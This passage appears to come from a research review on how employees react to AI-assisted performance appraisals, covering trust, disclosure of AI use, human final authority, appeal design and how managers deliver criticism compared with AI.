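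That gap is only 0.11 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the human team would give the higher fairness rating roughly 53% of the time. The same calculation for Lee's call-centre scenario gives about 95%. Part of the difference may be because Lee's participants compared the algorithm with a manager who listens to the employee's calls, while the university's staff compared it with a central team that might never have met them. Both university ratings were below the midpoint of 4, so staff did not much like either option.

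Employees cared slightly more about what the process measured than about who ran it. They rated decisions based on profitability, hours and project completion at 3.30, and decisions based on leadership, attitudes and potential at 3.58. A human team that looks only at numbers can therefore cause some of the same resentment as an algorithm.

These experiments are also old by the standards of the technology. Lee's participants were judging the software of 2016, when people had good reason to doubt that a computer could understand a conversation. Many employees now use language models every day and may no longer share those doubts. Marót and colleagues collected their data in 2025 and still found a strong preference for the human author. Everyone read the same text, so the preference can't come from a belief that AI writes badly. They suggest that AI may have the expertise people expect of a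 credible evaluator but not the goodwill, though they measured neither.

### When employees expect a biased manager

Most of these studies describe a manager with no particular history, but a real employee may know that her manager dislikes her. Yunshil Cha's *Employees' Reactions to Algorithmic Performance Evaluation*, published in the *Journal of Information Systems*, tests this situation. The University of New Hampshire, where Cha teaches accounting, summarises the paper in *How Do Employees Feel About AI-driven Performance Evaluations?* (2025).

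Cha asked 120 people to imagine working for a company where either a supervisor or an AI would evaluate them, according to the University of New Hampshire (2025). Both used the same criteria, including hours, completed tasks, teamwork, leadership and potential. Some participants read that the supervisor had earlier recommended them for promotion over their teammates, while others read that he had recommended the teammates instead. Participants then rated their trust in the evaluation from 1 to 7.

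| Supervisor's earlier recommendation | Trust in the supervisor's evaluation | Trust in the AI's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 5.08 | 4.43 |
| The teammates | 2.71 | 4.66 |

People who expected the supervisor to favour them trusted him somewhat more than the AI, while those who expected him to be against them trusted the AI far more. Almost all of this change came from lower trust in the supervisor, which fell by 2.37 points, while trust in the AI rose by only 0.23.

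This is compatible with the earlier findings. Derek Harmon, one of Newman's co-authors, told Michigan Ross that people believe machines are more consistent than humans but can never really "know" us. When software replaces a manager she trusts, an employee loses an evaluator who knows how her year went. An employee who thinks her manager will use that knowledge against her may prefer an evaluator that lacks it.

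Other research supports the first half of Harmon's account. A study described by Indiana University's Kelley School of Business found that employees generally believe AI is less biased, regardless of their demographics. *Perceived Fairness of Human Managers Compared with Artificial Intelligence* (Qin, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment in which employees considered AI fairer and more accurate than the average manager. However, those evaluations were structured and had plenty of data, which makes them similar to Lee's maintenance scenario, where people didn't mind the algorithm either.

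The supervisor in Cha's study had already taken sides in every scenario that the university describes, so the results are weak evidence of how employees react to an ordinary manager whom they have no reason to suspect. The participants could also assume that the AI was neutral. In practice, a biased manager may have supplied the notes or past ratings that the software uses. An employee who welcomes the software because it seems to avoid her manager's opinion would then receive that same opinion and trust it more.

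An average doesn't show an employer which of its staff feel this way. In a team of ten, eight people may want their manager to write the review and two may dread it. Giving all ten an AI-written review would disappoint the eight and might not protect the other two. A second human reviewer, or a right to have someone else examine the evidence, would address the suspected bias more directly.

### The incentive to hide AI use

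A manager has a reason not to mention using AI if employees trust her less for admitting it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. The experiments covered several kinds of people and tasks, and the journal's notice, *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*, lists supervisors among the people covered. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The drop was smaller, but still present, among people who like technology or think AI is accurate.

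The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. This makes it more likely that the small gap Marót and colleagues observed for AI-refined text was real.

However, *The transparency dilemma* also found that trust falls further when a third party exposes the AI use. Suppose that disclosure costs a manager *d* in trust, that exposure costs *x*, and that the chance of exposure is *p*. If she cares only about trust, hiding pays when

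*p* < *d*/*x*

If exposure of AI use does 1.5 times as much harm as disclosing it, hiding it does less harm on average as long as the chance of exposure is below two thirds. For a single review, the chance is almost certainly below that, since the employee sees only the final text.

The more reviews a manager writes with AI, the more likely employees are to find out. Suppose she writes twelve a year and each has a 3% chance of revealing that she used AI, perhaps because two colleagues compare theirs and find the same sentence. The chance that at least one reveals it is about 31% in the first year and 67% over three years. A manager who thinks only about this year's reviews will underestimate the risk. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how often employees find out.

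In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclose AI use are trusted less because they seem less typical of their role, less committed to their work and less authentic. Seeming atypical should matter less as AI use becomes normal. Doubts about commitment and authenticity may last longer in appraisals, because employees expect their managers to put some effort into a review and to mean what it says. Schilke and Reimann also warn that people who follow a disclosure rule lose their colleagues' trust, while those who ignore it do not.

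When managers hide their use of AI, they can eventually hurt managers who don't use it. Dellarocas (2026) writes in *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews* that most companies use generative AI to produce polished versions of traditional reviews more quickly. As employees learn this, they may suspect AI behind any fluent paragraph. Marót and colleagues' averages allow a rough estimate of the harm. Suppose an employee thinks there is a one-in-three chance that her manager sent an AI text unchanged and a two-in-three chance that he wrote it himself. If her reaction is the average of the two, weighted by those chances, she will rate the relationship at 4.20 even if he wrote every word. That is about the same rating as for a manager who openly used AI to refine his own text.

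Schilke and Reimann (The Conversation, 2025) say an employer can leave disclosure of AI use to the individual, require it from everyone, or build a workplace where people regard AI use as normal. They say a mandatory rule can work if the employer enforces it strictly, for instance with AI detectors, because employees then face the threat of exposure.

AI-text detectors are poorly suited to appraisals. At best, a detector shows who chose the words, but the employee mostly needs to know who judged her work. A detector could flag a manager who rates her team carefully and then has AI correct the grammar, yet miss one who rewords the software's opinion. The employer would learn more from the manager's dated notes and first rating, which show whether she had formed a view before the software produced a draft.

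A disclosure can draw the same distinction. "This review was prepared with the help of AI" could describe anything from a spelling check to an unread draft, so a cautious employee may assume her manager never read it. "I chose the rating and wrote the examples from my notes, then used AI to shorten the text" shows her which parts to discuss with her manager. The evidence on softer wording suggests that even this statement will reduce trust somewhat, and a manager who only approved a draft can't honestly make it. Most of the evidence that disclosure lowers trust comes from outside real workplaces, but Tong and colleagues (2021) tested disclosure on employees at work in *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*.

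## How final authority, employee choice and appeal affect acceptance

Telling an employee that her manager used AI doesn't tell her who had the final say or whether she can still change the result. Three powers matter here: the manager's power to decide the rating, the employee's power to influence how she is evaluated (such as a right to ask for a human evaluator), and her power to contest a result she thinks is wrong. An employer can grant one of these without the others. For example, a manager with full authority may refuse to hear objections, while an employee whose rating comes straight from software may be able to appeal to a person.

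Researchers have mostly measured satisfaction, perceived fairness or stated preferences. These are related to acceptance, but an employee can be satisfied with a generous rating that she doesn't believe.

### Who decides and who chooses

*The Role of AI in Performance Appraisal* (Pan, Froese and Xue, 2025) reports three vignette experiments with a total of 1,002 full-time employees of large American organisations. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how satisfied they would be with an appraisal.

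In two of the experiments, some participants read that the AI's evaluation entirely determined their result. Others read that their supervisor determined it and could consider or ignore the AI's evaluation. In the third experiment, some participants could choose between a human and an AI evaluation, while the rest had to accept AI. Pan and colleagues also varied other features of the AI, including how hard it was to understand and use. They then surveyed 321 American employees who said they had had an AI-based appraisal at work.

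| Factor | Effect on satisfaction in the experiments | Association in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| More AI authority | −0.10 and −0.34 | −0.10 |
| More employee choice | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| More complex AI | −0.18 and −0.17 | −0.47 |

These standardised coefficients give the change in satisfaction, in standard deviations, when a factor rises by one standard deviation and the other factors in the analysis stay the same. On the seven-point scale, AI authority lowered satisfaction by 0.38 points in one experiment and by about 0.9 in the other, while choice raised it by 0.88.

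The smaller effect of AI authority only just reached statistical significance, but the two experiments' results are more consistent than they seem. Participants' ratings of how much power the AI had differed by 1.4 points between the two versions in the first experiment and by 3.0 points in the second, although the wording was the same. In both experiments, satisfaction fell by about 0.3 points for each extra point in this rating. Participants in the first experiment also learned whether their score was above or below average, which may have distracted them from who decided it.

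The supervisor in these descriptions was completely free to ignore the AI, but participants did not learn whether he read any records or knew the employee's work. The description would also fit a manager who approves every draft without reading it. The experiments therefore show that people prefer a human to hold the authority, but not how they would react if they saw that person fail to use it.

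The effect of choice is harder to interpret because people who could choose were free to pick a human, while everyone else had to accept AI. Someone who dislikes AI would be happier in the first group even if she didn't care about having a choice. To separate the effect of having a choice from the effect of avoiding AI, researchers would need a third group whose employer assigns them a human evaluator without asking.

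Letting employees choose their evaluator also causes a practical problem if human and AI evaluators grade differently. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers tried to produce an iron pickaxe by working through a series of technologies. Human managers, who were top performers in an earlier training phase, rated 46% of workers "advanced". An algorithm that judged workers by their pace rated 1% "advanced", and managers who saw its recommendation before deciding rated 31% "advanced".

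If those grades set a bonus, nearly everyone would have a financial reason to choose the human, and two equally good workers could receive different bonuses because they chose different evaluators. The preference for human authority may also come partly from a reasonable guess that a person will grade more generously.

An employer could avoid this by having the same evaluator grade everyone but letting employees help choose the evidence. For example, each employee could pick three pieces of work that the evaluator must read. Pan and colleagues tested only the choice of evaluator, so it is unknown whether a choice of evidence would raise satisfaction as much.

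### Why procedural justice did not explain the dislike of AI authority

Pan and colleagues expected people to be less satisfied with AI authority because they would find the procedure less fair. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect is explained by another measured factor. Perceived procedural fairness accounted for −0.08 points of the effect in the experiment, which was not distinguishable from zero, and 0.00 points in the survey. By contrast, it accounted for 0.41 points of the 0.88-point effect of choice.

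One possible explanation is that opposite judgements cancelled out. The procedural justice scale covered whether employees could express their views and whether the procedure was consistent, unbiased and ethical. People may think that an AI is more consistent than a supervisor but gives them less chance to speak. The combined score would then barely change. Pan and colleagues analysed only that score, so this remains a guess.

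People may also want recognition from someone who knows their work, which the scale did not measure. If so, employers will not remove the dissatisfaction by making their software more consistent.

The result for choice also needs some caution because participants rated fairness and satisfaction in the same questionnaire. Those who were pleased to have a choice may have given higher ratings on every question.

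### Why the survey seems to contradict itself

Employees in the survey who reported more AI authority were, if anything, slightly more satisfied. The correlation among 321 people was 0.10, which was not statistically significant, but the coefficient in the table for the same people is −0.10.

The sign changes because more powerful AI tended to come with other things that employees liked. The raw correlation is approximately the coefficient for AI authority plus a contribution from each other factor, which is that factor's coefficient multiplied by its correlation with AI authority. The published figures give:

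| Source of the correlation | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| AI authority itself | | −0.10 |
| Complexity | −0.47 × −0.21 | +0.10 |
| Human-like qualities | 0.16 × 0.37 | +0.06 |
| Employee choice | 0.14 × 0.26 | +0.04 |
| A good appraisal result | 0.19 × 0.17 | +0.03 |
| All other factors | | −0.02 |
| Total | | +0.11 |

The total matches the reported correlation, allowing for rounding. Employees whose AI had more authority also tended to find it simpler and more human-like, have more choice, and have received better results. Together, these factors outweighed the small negative association with authority itself.

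The negative coefficient is more relevant to an employer that wants to give its existing software more authority and change nothing else. But the positive correlation shows that employees are not necessarily unhappy where AI has a lot of influence. The coefficient is also adjusted only for the differences that Pan and colleagues measured.

The survey's measure of authority is also loose. Its three questions covered how much the AI influenced the appraisal procedures, the way the employee's own appraisal was done, and its result. The AI could score high on all three even if a manager made every final decision.

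AI authority also correlated positively with trust in AI (0.36), but this is weak evidence that giving software more authority makes people trust it. In the two experiments that varied authority, the correlation was close to zero. The trust questions covered whether employees could depend on AI applications in their own jobs, not whether they trusted AI to judge them. Employers may also give AI more authority where staff already use and like it.

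Another limitation is that the survey included few employees with bad results, who are the most likely to question who decided and to want an appeal. About 91% of respondents said they had received a rather positive result compared with their peers or their usual appraisals.

Complexity had the largest coefficient in the survey, but the experiments are a better guide to its effect. In the survey, an employee who is annoyed about her appraisal may also describe the software as confusing, which would inflate the association. The experiments avoid that problem, and their coefficients were less than half as large. However, they described the complex AI as both hard to understand and hard for the company to control, and the lack of control would also give people reason to doubt the result.

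### Explanation, oversight and appeal tested separately

An employer that adds human oversight often adds explanations and an appeal with it, so it is hard to tell which of them employees value. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) varied all three independently in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, but for bank loans, not appraisals. They had 267 people read about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application an algorithm had rejected.

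Some participants read an explanation that gave the weight of each factor and the changes that would have led to approval. Some read that a bank employee oversaw the decision when the algorithm had low confidence in it. Participants also read one of three statements about appeals: Kim could not appeal, could object and add information so that the original decision-maker could reconsider, or could ask a different person to decide again from the same information.

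The right to appeal made the procedure seem fairer, and the two kinds of appeal had about the same effect. Explanations made people rate the bank's information more highly but did not significantly change how fair they found the procedure. Human oversight had no detectable effect on perceived fairness. The researchers calculated that the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one.

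The kind of oversight probably explains this. The bank employee looked only at uncertain cases, so participants could not know whether anyone had looked at Kim's. Similarly, an employee would not know whether anyone had checked her score if her company had a specialist check only the unusual ones.

Even with an appeal, people felt that Kim had little say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's opportunity to express views at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could object and add information, and −0.65 when a new person would decide. An appeal thus raised the ratings, but Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and others in which none of several appeal designs improved perceived fairness.

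The closest workplace test is about hiring. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems each and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The researchers set each system's features at random, so they could estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a system.

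| Change to the hiring system | Change in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | +28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
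| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | +6.8 |

Having a human make the final decision mattered more to these job seekers than being able to appeal or choose their evaluator, and about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds. This result appears to conflict with the loan experiment, but Wang and colleagues point out that they told people who decides, whereas the loan experiment described only who supervises.

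Job seekers slightly preferred a human who decides after seeing the AI's suggestions over one who chooses only among applicants the AI has passed, where nobody reviews the people the AI rejected. This preference was no stronger when the AI made more mistakes, so worry about mistakes may not explain it.

These choices were hypothetical, and appealing took applicants no time or effort. Employees' preferences could be stronger, because an employee who dislikes a system would have to leave her job to avoid it, while an applicant can apply elsewhere. However, nobody appears to have run an experiment that varies whether employees can appeal a real appraisal. Mim and Taer (2026) argue in *Why Black Box AI Performance Reviews Undermine Procedural Justice Over Time* that unexplained ratings wear down employees' sense of fairness when they cannot effectively challenge them, but the paper proposes a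 framework without testing it.

Weak evidence also suggests that combining people and AI does not always seem fairer than using AI alone. *The Human Touch in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Decision-Making* (Gescher, 2023), a master's thesis at the Universidade Católica Portuguesa, compared full automation with three combinations of people and AI for deciding promotions, bonuses and training. The 797 employees in the experiment did not find every combination fairer than full automation. They preferred one in which people and AI each handled the parts of the evaluation they were suited to.

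### Why a popular appeal can still be useless

Wang and colleagues found that people valued an appeal almost the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If people wanted appeals mainly to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more at the higher error rate. People may value an appeal as a sign of respect, or they may doubt that it would work in a system that makes so many errors. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

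Wang and colleagues also cite 1990 research by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, which found that people judge a procedure as fairer when they can give their views, even if it is too late to change the decision. An employer could therefore make its appraisals more acceptable by offering an appeal that never changes a rating. Satisfaction surveys would not reveal this problem, so the employer has to count how many ratings its appeals change and check a sample of the rejected appeals against the records.

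People also prefer human reviewers for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) proposes that people see a human as easier to influence and so more likely to give them a good result. In its online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. A reviewer who can be influenced can correct an error, but she may also give a better rating to whoever argues best. Requiring her to name the fact that changed her mind would limit this.

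### An appeal that could change a rating

The person who reviews an appeal should not be the manager who set the rating or someone who reports to that manager. The reviewer needs the authority to change the rating. If she doesn't know the work, she must be able to question someone who does.

Most existing appeals procedures deal with human mistakes, such as a manager's grudge. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed submissions about contesting algorithmic decisions and found that few considered whether existing procedures would suit algorithms, which are often opaque. A personnel manager who is good at resolving grudges may not know that the software measures communication by meeting attendance. Whoever runs the software should give her a written answer when she asks how it works.

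An appeal needs both a new reviewer and new evidence, and each of the two appeals in the loan experiment provides only one of these. If the employee can add information but the same person or system reconsiders the case, the original bias may remain. A new reviewer who sees only the original information will probably repeat any error in it, such as the omission of six weeks of sick leave.

*Conceptualising Contestability* also raises the question of whether a reviewer may rely on the information that the algorithm used. She will usually need to, since it includes the records in dispute, but she should check separately whether the records are accurate and whether they measure the right thing. Reading the employee's evidence before seeing the software's score would also help, for the same reason that managers should give their own ratings before seeing it.

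The employee needs to see this file too, and she may need help with it. Yurrita and others interviewed 21 people about contesting decisions by public AI systems. The participants, who all had experience renting out their homes, wanted help making sense of a decision, support in contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible. At work, a union representative or a colleague could give some of this help, and the employer could name one person who must answer questions about the rating.

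The employee's time to appeal should start when she receives the file, not when she learns her rating. Otherwise the employer could use up most of the period by sending it late. Ten working days would be reasonable for her, and the reviewer could have two weeks to reply, the limit EU law sets for platforms. A fast answer may matter more to people than who gives it. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lyons and others in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about the reviewer's identity.

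While an employee appeals a rating, the employer should mark it as provisional and keep it out of decisions on promotion or dismissal. The employer can still pay everyone's bonus on time by paying the employee the amount that goes with the disputed rating and reserving some money for corrections.

The reserve for successful appeals can be small. Suppose 200 employees share a bonus pool of $600,000, 10% of them appeal, 30% of the appeals succeed, and each successful appeal adds an average of $1,500 to the employee's bonus. The expected cost is 200 × 0.10 × 0.30 × $1,500 = $9,000, or 1.5% of the pool. If the employer limits the number of top ratings, it should let successful appeals exceed the limit, so that correcting one employee's rating does not lower a colleague's.

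An appeal should also not leave the employee with a worse result. If the reviewer can lower a 3 to a 2, an employee who is fairly sure she deserves a 4 may decide not to appeal.

### What appeals miss

An appeal process can correct only the errors that employees bring to it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 ratings are too low. If 20% of those 50 employees appeal and the reviewer corrects 60% of their ratings, the process fixes 50 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 6 errors and leaves 44. A perfect reviewer would fix only 10, but the original reviewer would fix 12 if twice as many of those employees appealed. In this example, an employer would gain more by making appeals easier and safer than by improving the reviewer.

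Employees also have no reason to appeal a rating that is too high. Managers are already more likely to question low scores than high ones, so appeals add a second check on low scores but do not correct inflated ones.

An employer can use each appeal to find other employees with the same problem. If a reviewer finds that the software counted one employee's leave as low output, the employer should recalculate the scores of everyone who took leave, including those who never complained.

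Employees could also catch some errors before there is anything to appeal. Lyons, Velloso and Miller suggest in *Challenging Decisions Made by Algorithm* that letting people check and correct the information a system has used may reduce later disputes. An employer could send each employee her records two weeks before calculating the scores. She could then add any missing sick leave herself, but she would still need an appeal if the records were accurate but measured the wrong thing.

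## What a manager's emotional skill adds when feedback is delivered

An employee can sometimes get a rating corrected without appealing. If her manager notices in the review meeting that she has gone quiet and asks why, she may mention a problem that no record shows and that he would probably never hear about if he only read out the score. Psychologists study this kind of skill as emotional intelligence. Most of the evidence on it comes from imagined scenarios, surveys, and training courses that did not involve AI.

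### How psychologists define and measure emotional intelligence

Emotional intelligence is usually defined as the ability to perceive, understand, manage and use emotions, according to *Training emotional competencies at the workplace* (Mehler, Balint and colleagues, 2024). In a review meeting, a manager perceives an emotion when he notices that the employee has stopped asking questions, and understands it if he works out that she is afraid of losing her job. He manages it by telling her early on what the rating will and won't affect, and by staying calm if she snaps at him.

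O'Connor, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *The Measurement of Emotional Intelligence*, count more than 30 widely used measures, which fall into three groups:

- Ability tests set problems with right and wrong answers, such as what someone might feel before a job interview. The best known is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT).
- Trait questionnaires ask people to describe their own typical behaviour and abilities.
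- Mixed measures add social skills and personality traits, and some collect ratings from supervisors, colleagues and subordinates.

Researchers dispute what these instruments measure. Ability tests often rely on experts to decide which answer is correct. Their scores also correlate strongly with IQ, so some psychologists doubt that they measure anything beyond general intelligence. In *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014) found that, for most questions, the people most likely to choose the best answer were not those with the strongest emotional ability.

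Questionnaires predict behaviour at work better than tests do, and O'Connor and colleagues recommend them for most purposes. But people are not always good judges of their own emotional skills, and critics argue that the questionnaires mostly measure ordinary personality traits. Mehler and colleagues add that tests and questionnaires correlate only weakly, so a manager could do well on one and badly on the other.

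An employer that wants only emotionally intelligent managers to deliver reviews will have trouble selecting them by self-report questionnaire, because the answers are easy to fake. A manager who knows that his score decides whether he keeps his team has a strong reason to describe himself as a good listener. Mehler and colleagues cite research in which managers rated their own emotional skills higher than their employees rated them. They also cite evidence that other people's ratings of a manager are more closely related to results at work than the manager's own ratings are. An employer would therefore learn more by asking employees whether their manager listened, and whether anything they told him changed the review.

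### What a manager can do in practice

No agreed standard defines which practices count as an "emotional-intelligence safeguard." An employer could use the term for a training course, a rule that managers must deliver low ratings in person, or an instruction to a chatbot to sound kinder. Specifying what the manager has to do is more useful than using the label.

Suppose software rates a support agent 2.6 out of 5, down from 3.4, because her replies slowed in April. Before the meeting, her manager checks the rota for circumstances not in the data and sees that two of her colleagues were away that month.

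He then considers what the score means for this person. She may have lost interest in the job, taken on harder tickets or been ill without telling anyone, and each calls for a different response. A new agent with the same score may just need more practice.

The manager gives the employee her result in conversation, tells her which records it came from, and asks about April before he offers his own explanation. He should leave her free not to answer, since the reason may be medical or private. He can ask, "Is there anything the records wouldn't show?", which lets her explain without pressing her to disclose an illness.

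An employee tells her manager that she took over complaint tickets from absent colleagues. He looks up the tickets. If they support her account and the employer has not yet finalized the ratings, he revises hers.

### Correcting a rating and softening it

Another manager could deliver the 2.6 just as kindly. He might praise the agent's patience, acknowledge that April was hard and offer his support, but leave the rating unchanged. The agent might like both managers equally, although only the first found out that the score was wrong.

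Gentle delivery is useful when the rating is right, because an employee who feels respected may find it easier to act on criticism. But it can do harm by persuading an employee to accept a rating that is wrong. In the earlier example, appeals fixed six of 50 ratings that were too low. If gentle delivery dissuades half of the employees who would have appealed, appeals fix only three.

Emotional skill could also make managers more lenient. A manager who is quick to notice disappointment may find it harder to bear, and raise the rating to end an uncomfortable meeting. The employee's distress is a good reason to slow down and ask questions, but it doesn't show that the score is wrong. The rule that a manager must name a relevant fact before departing from a score also helps here, because it lets him raise the agent's rating for handling her colleagues' complaints but not for crying in the meeting.

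An employer can check which kind of skill its managers are using by recording how many ratings change after review meetings, and why. If no ratings change after 500 meetings, either the ratings were all correct already or the meetings had no influence on them.

### Shame after a manager's criticism and anger after AI's

Several experiments have compared criticism from a person with criticism from AI. None of them varied how skilfully the person delivered it, so they show how people react to the source of criticism but not whether a manager's skill in delivering it can improve that reaction.

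In the first study of *Shame or Anger?* (2026), 265 working adults in China read about Chen Yu, a software engineer whose employer had labelled ten of its 200 engineers "below standard". The head of the appraisal team and his staff made the decision in one version, and an AI system made it in the other. Participants used scales from 1 to 5 to rate how Chen Yu would feel.

Participants expected Chen Yu to feel more shame after the leader's criticism (3.57) than after the AI's (2.88), and slightly more anger after the AI's (2.25) than after the leader's (2.05). The paper lists the pooled standard deviations, 0.777 for shame and 0.762 for anger, as effect sizes, which makes the two effects look nearly equal. Calculated from the averages, the effect sizes are about 0.89 for shame and only 0.27 for anger. Both anger ratings are well below the midpoint of 3, so participants didn't expect Chen Yu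 to be very angry in either case.

The company in the story announced the results on its internal platform without scores, criteria or explanation, and nobody discussed the result with Chen Yu. The public announcement probably added to the shame. A manager who delivers criticism privately and explains it might cause much less shame than this leader did.

The second study surveyed 659 employees at nine Chinese companies. Those who reported more criticism from their leader also reported more shame and more effort to improve their skills and seek out new work. Those who reported more criticism from AI also reported more anger and more effort to avoid demanding tasks. The link between a leader's criticism and shame was weaker among employees who trusted their leader, which suggests that how managers behave the rest of the year may matter as much as how they run the meeting.

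The survey's correlations between emotions and behaviour are suspiciously high, at 0.86 for shame and improvement and 0.88 for anger and avoidance. Given how consistently people answered each set of questions, we would normally expect correlations of at most about 0.87 and 0.86 respectively, even if the emotion and the behaviour always went together. People answered everything in one questionnaire, so a general tendency to agree or disagree with statements may have inflated the results.

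Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback*, reached a less encouraging conclusion about shame in experiments with 772 people in China and the United States. They also found more shame after a leader's criticism than after AI criticism, but in their experiments shame led to withdrawal, which ranges from daydreaming and lateness to resignation. Criticism from AI did more damage to people's confidence that they could do the job, which also led to withdrawal. The loss of confidence was greater among people who thought they knew a lot about AI, perhaps because they took its judgement more seriously.

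The two papers measured different behaviour, so both could be right. An ashamed employee may sign up for a course and also avoid her manager. Her response may depend on whether she sees a way to improve. Alicia Grandey, a psychologist at Penn State, told HRD that employees who take criticism to heart without seeing a way forward may feel shame and disengage, while those who blame the supervisor may become angry, withdraw or retaliate. A manager can suggest a way forward, but neither paper tested whether doing so changes the effect of shame. Grandey also notes that employees are more likely to be fearful where one bad review can lead to dismissal, however the manager delivers the review.

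### When AI criticism motivates people more

Hein and colleagues (2024), in *Acceptance and motivational effect of AI-driven feedback in the workplace*, varied both the source of feedback and whether it was positive or negative. In their first study, 263 participants in Germany, about half of them students, imagined receiving feedback on an important task from a human supervisor or an AI. They answered on scales from 1 to 7.

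Feedback from the AI motivated people less on average (3.6 compared with 4.1), entirely because they found praise more motivating from a human. Criticism was slightly more motivating from the AI. That would support a simple policy of having managers deliver praise and software deliver criticism.

However, the pattern disappeared when Hein and colleagues repeated the study with 449 people, most of them employees. This time, the human's feedback was more motivating whether it was positive or negative, and people accepted it more readily. The two studies' results differ by more than chance would usually produce, so students and employees may react differently. The replication is the better guide for employers because it was larger and its participants had more work experience.

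In both studies, the largest difference was in whom people would ask for more feedback. In the replication, they rated their willingness to go back to the human at 5.0 and to the AI at 3.1. In an appraisal, an employee who doesn't want to continue the conversation is unlikely to mention what the records missed.

Hein and colleagues attribute part of the human's advantage to social distance. They measured it by asking people to choose one of seven pictures of two circles that were closer together or further apart. The AI seemed only slightly more distant than the supervisor (in the replication, 6.0 versus 5.7, where 7 is the most distant), so the imagined supervisor was almost a stranger too. A real manager who knows the employee well might have a larger advantage, and one the employee dislikes might have none.

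Wang, Long and colleagues (2024), in *A Human-Machine Comparative Study on Employee Motivation for Performance Improvement*, found that the kind of work matters. In the first of their four experiments, 128 people imagined being call-centre sales staff and read that their performance was below average. In the other three, a total of 470 employees completed tasks and learned that they ranked near the bottom. Some had objective tasks, such as forecasting sales, and others had subjective ones, such as resolving a conflict between colleagues. Everyone then rated how much they wanted to improve on a scale from 1 to 7.

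| Experiment | Task | Criticism from a person | Criticism from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (128 people) | Call-centre sales, imagined | 4.94 | 5.49 |
| 2 (160 people) | Objective | 4.60 | 5.71 |
| 2 | Subjective | 6.13 | 5.63 |
| 3 (150 people) | Objective | 4.35 | 5.60 |
| 3 | Subjective | 4.92 | 4.57 |
| 4 (160 people) | Objective | 5.09 | 6.19 |
| 4 | Subjective | 6.43 | 5.95 |

AI criticism was more motivating for objective tasks in all three experiments that compared the two kinds. Criticism from a person was more motivating for subjective tasks, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance in the third.

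In the second and fourth experiments, criticism from the AI motivated people about equally for both kinds of task, while criticism from a person motivated them much more for subjective tasks than for the other kind. People may have thought that a human assessor had little to add to a sales forecast but could tell whether they had handled a conflict well.

In the third experiment, Wang and colleagues also asked people what they thought explained their result. The more people attributed it to their own effort or ability, the more they wanted to improve. They made this attribution more after AI criticism of objective tasks and after human criticism of subjective ones. They rated the two sources as equally accurate, so perceived accuracy doesn't explain the difference.

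These experiments had people do real tasks, but the ranking was the same whatever they did. In the fourth experiment, participants also received comments on their actual answers, but trained experimenters wrote both the comments attributed to the "human" and those attributed to the "AI". The human was also a stranger who sent a written message, so participants never talked with their own manager. Wanting to improve a few minutes after criticism is also easier than improving over the next six months.

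### Why the studies disagree

Averaged over all tasks, AI criticism was more motivating in Wang and colleagues' experiments but less motivating in Hein and colleagues' replication. Part of the reason may be the mix of tasks. In Wang and colleagues' second experiment, AI had an advantage of 1.11 points on objective tasks and a disadvantage of 0.50 on subjective ones. If a share *s* of the work is objective, the average difference is

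1.11*s* − 0.50(1 − *s*)

AI does better overall when *s*, the share of objective tasks, is above about 0.31, as it was in the experiment, where half of the tasks were objective. By the same figures, a person would do better in a job where only a fifth of the work is objective.

The human in the German experiments was the participant's imagined supervisor, while Wang and colleagues mostly used a specialist assessor rather than the participant's own manager. Wang and colleagues also told participants that experts had designed the AI's criteria, which may have made it more credible. Culture could also matter, since *The Effect of Feedback Valence and Feedback Source on Employee Feedback Adoption*, a Chinese study, cites earlier findings that employees feel they lose less face when negative advice comes from AI. No experiment has varied all of these factors together, so it is unclear how much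 each contributes.

The safest conclusion for appraisal is that software can report what it has counted, while a person should handle judgements about teamwork, leadership or communication. An employee could read her response times and error counts privately before the meeting, which might spare her some embarrassment. Her manager could then spend the meeting on what the figures mean and what they omit. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

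### Do emotionally intelligent employees welcome AI feedback?

A separate claim is that employees with higher emotional intelligence respond better to feedback from AI. That claim is about the recipient's emotional intelligence, so we can't use it to judge whether managers need emotional skill to deliver the feedback.

In *Emotional Intelligence and AI in the Workplace*, Izgi and Rasche surveyed 248 office workers in the Netherlands, Germany, France and Spain between 2022 and 2024. Workers with higher emotional intelligence rated AI-assisted feedback more favourably. This correlation could have several causes. For example, people who are content at work may rate both themselves and their employer's software more highly.

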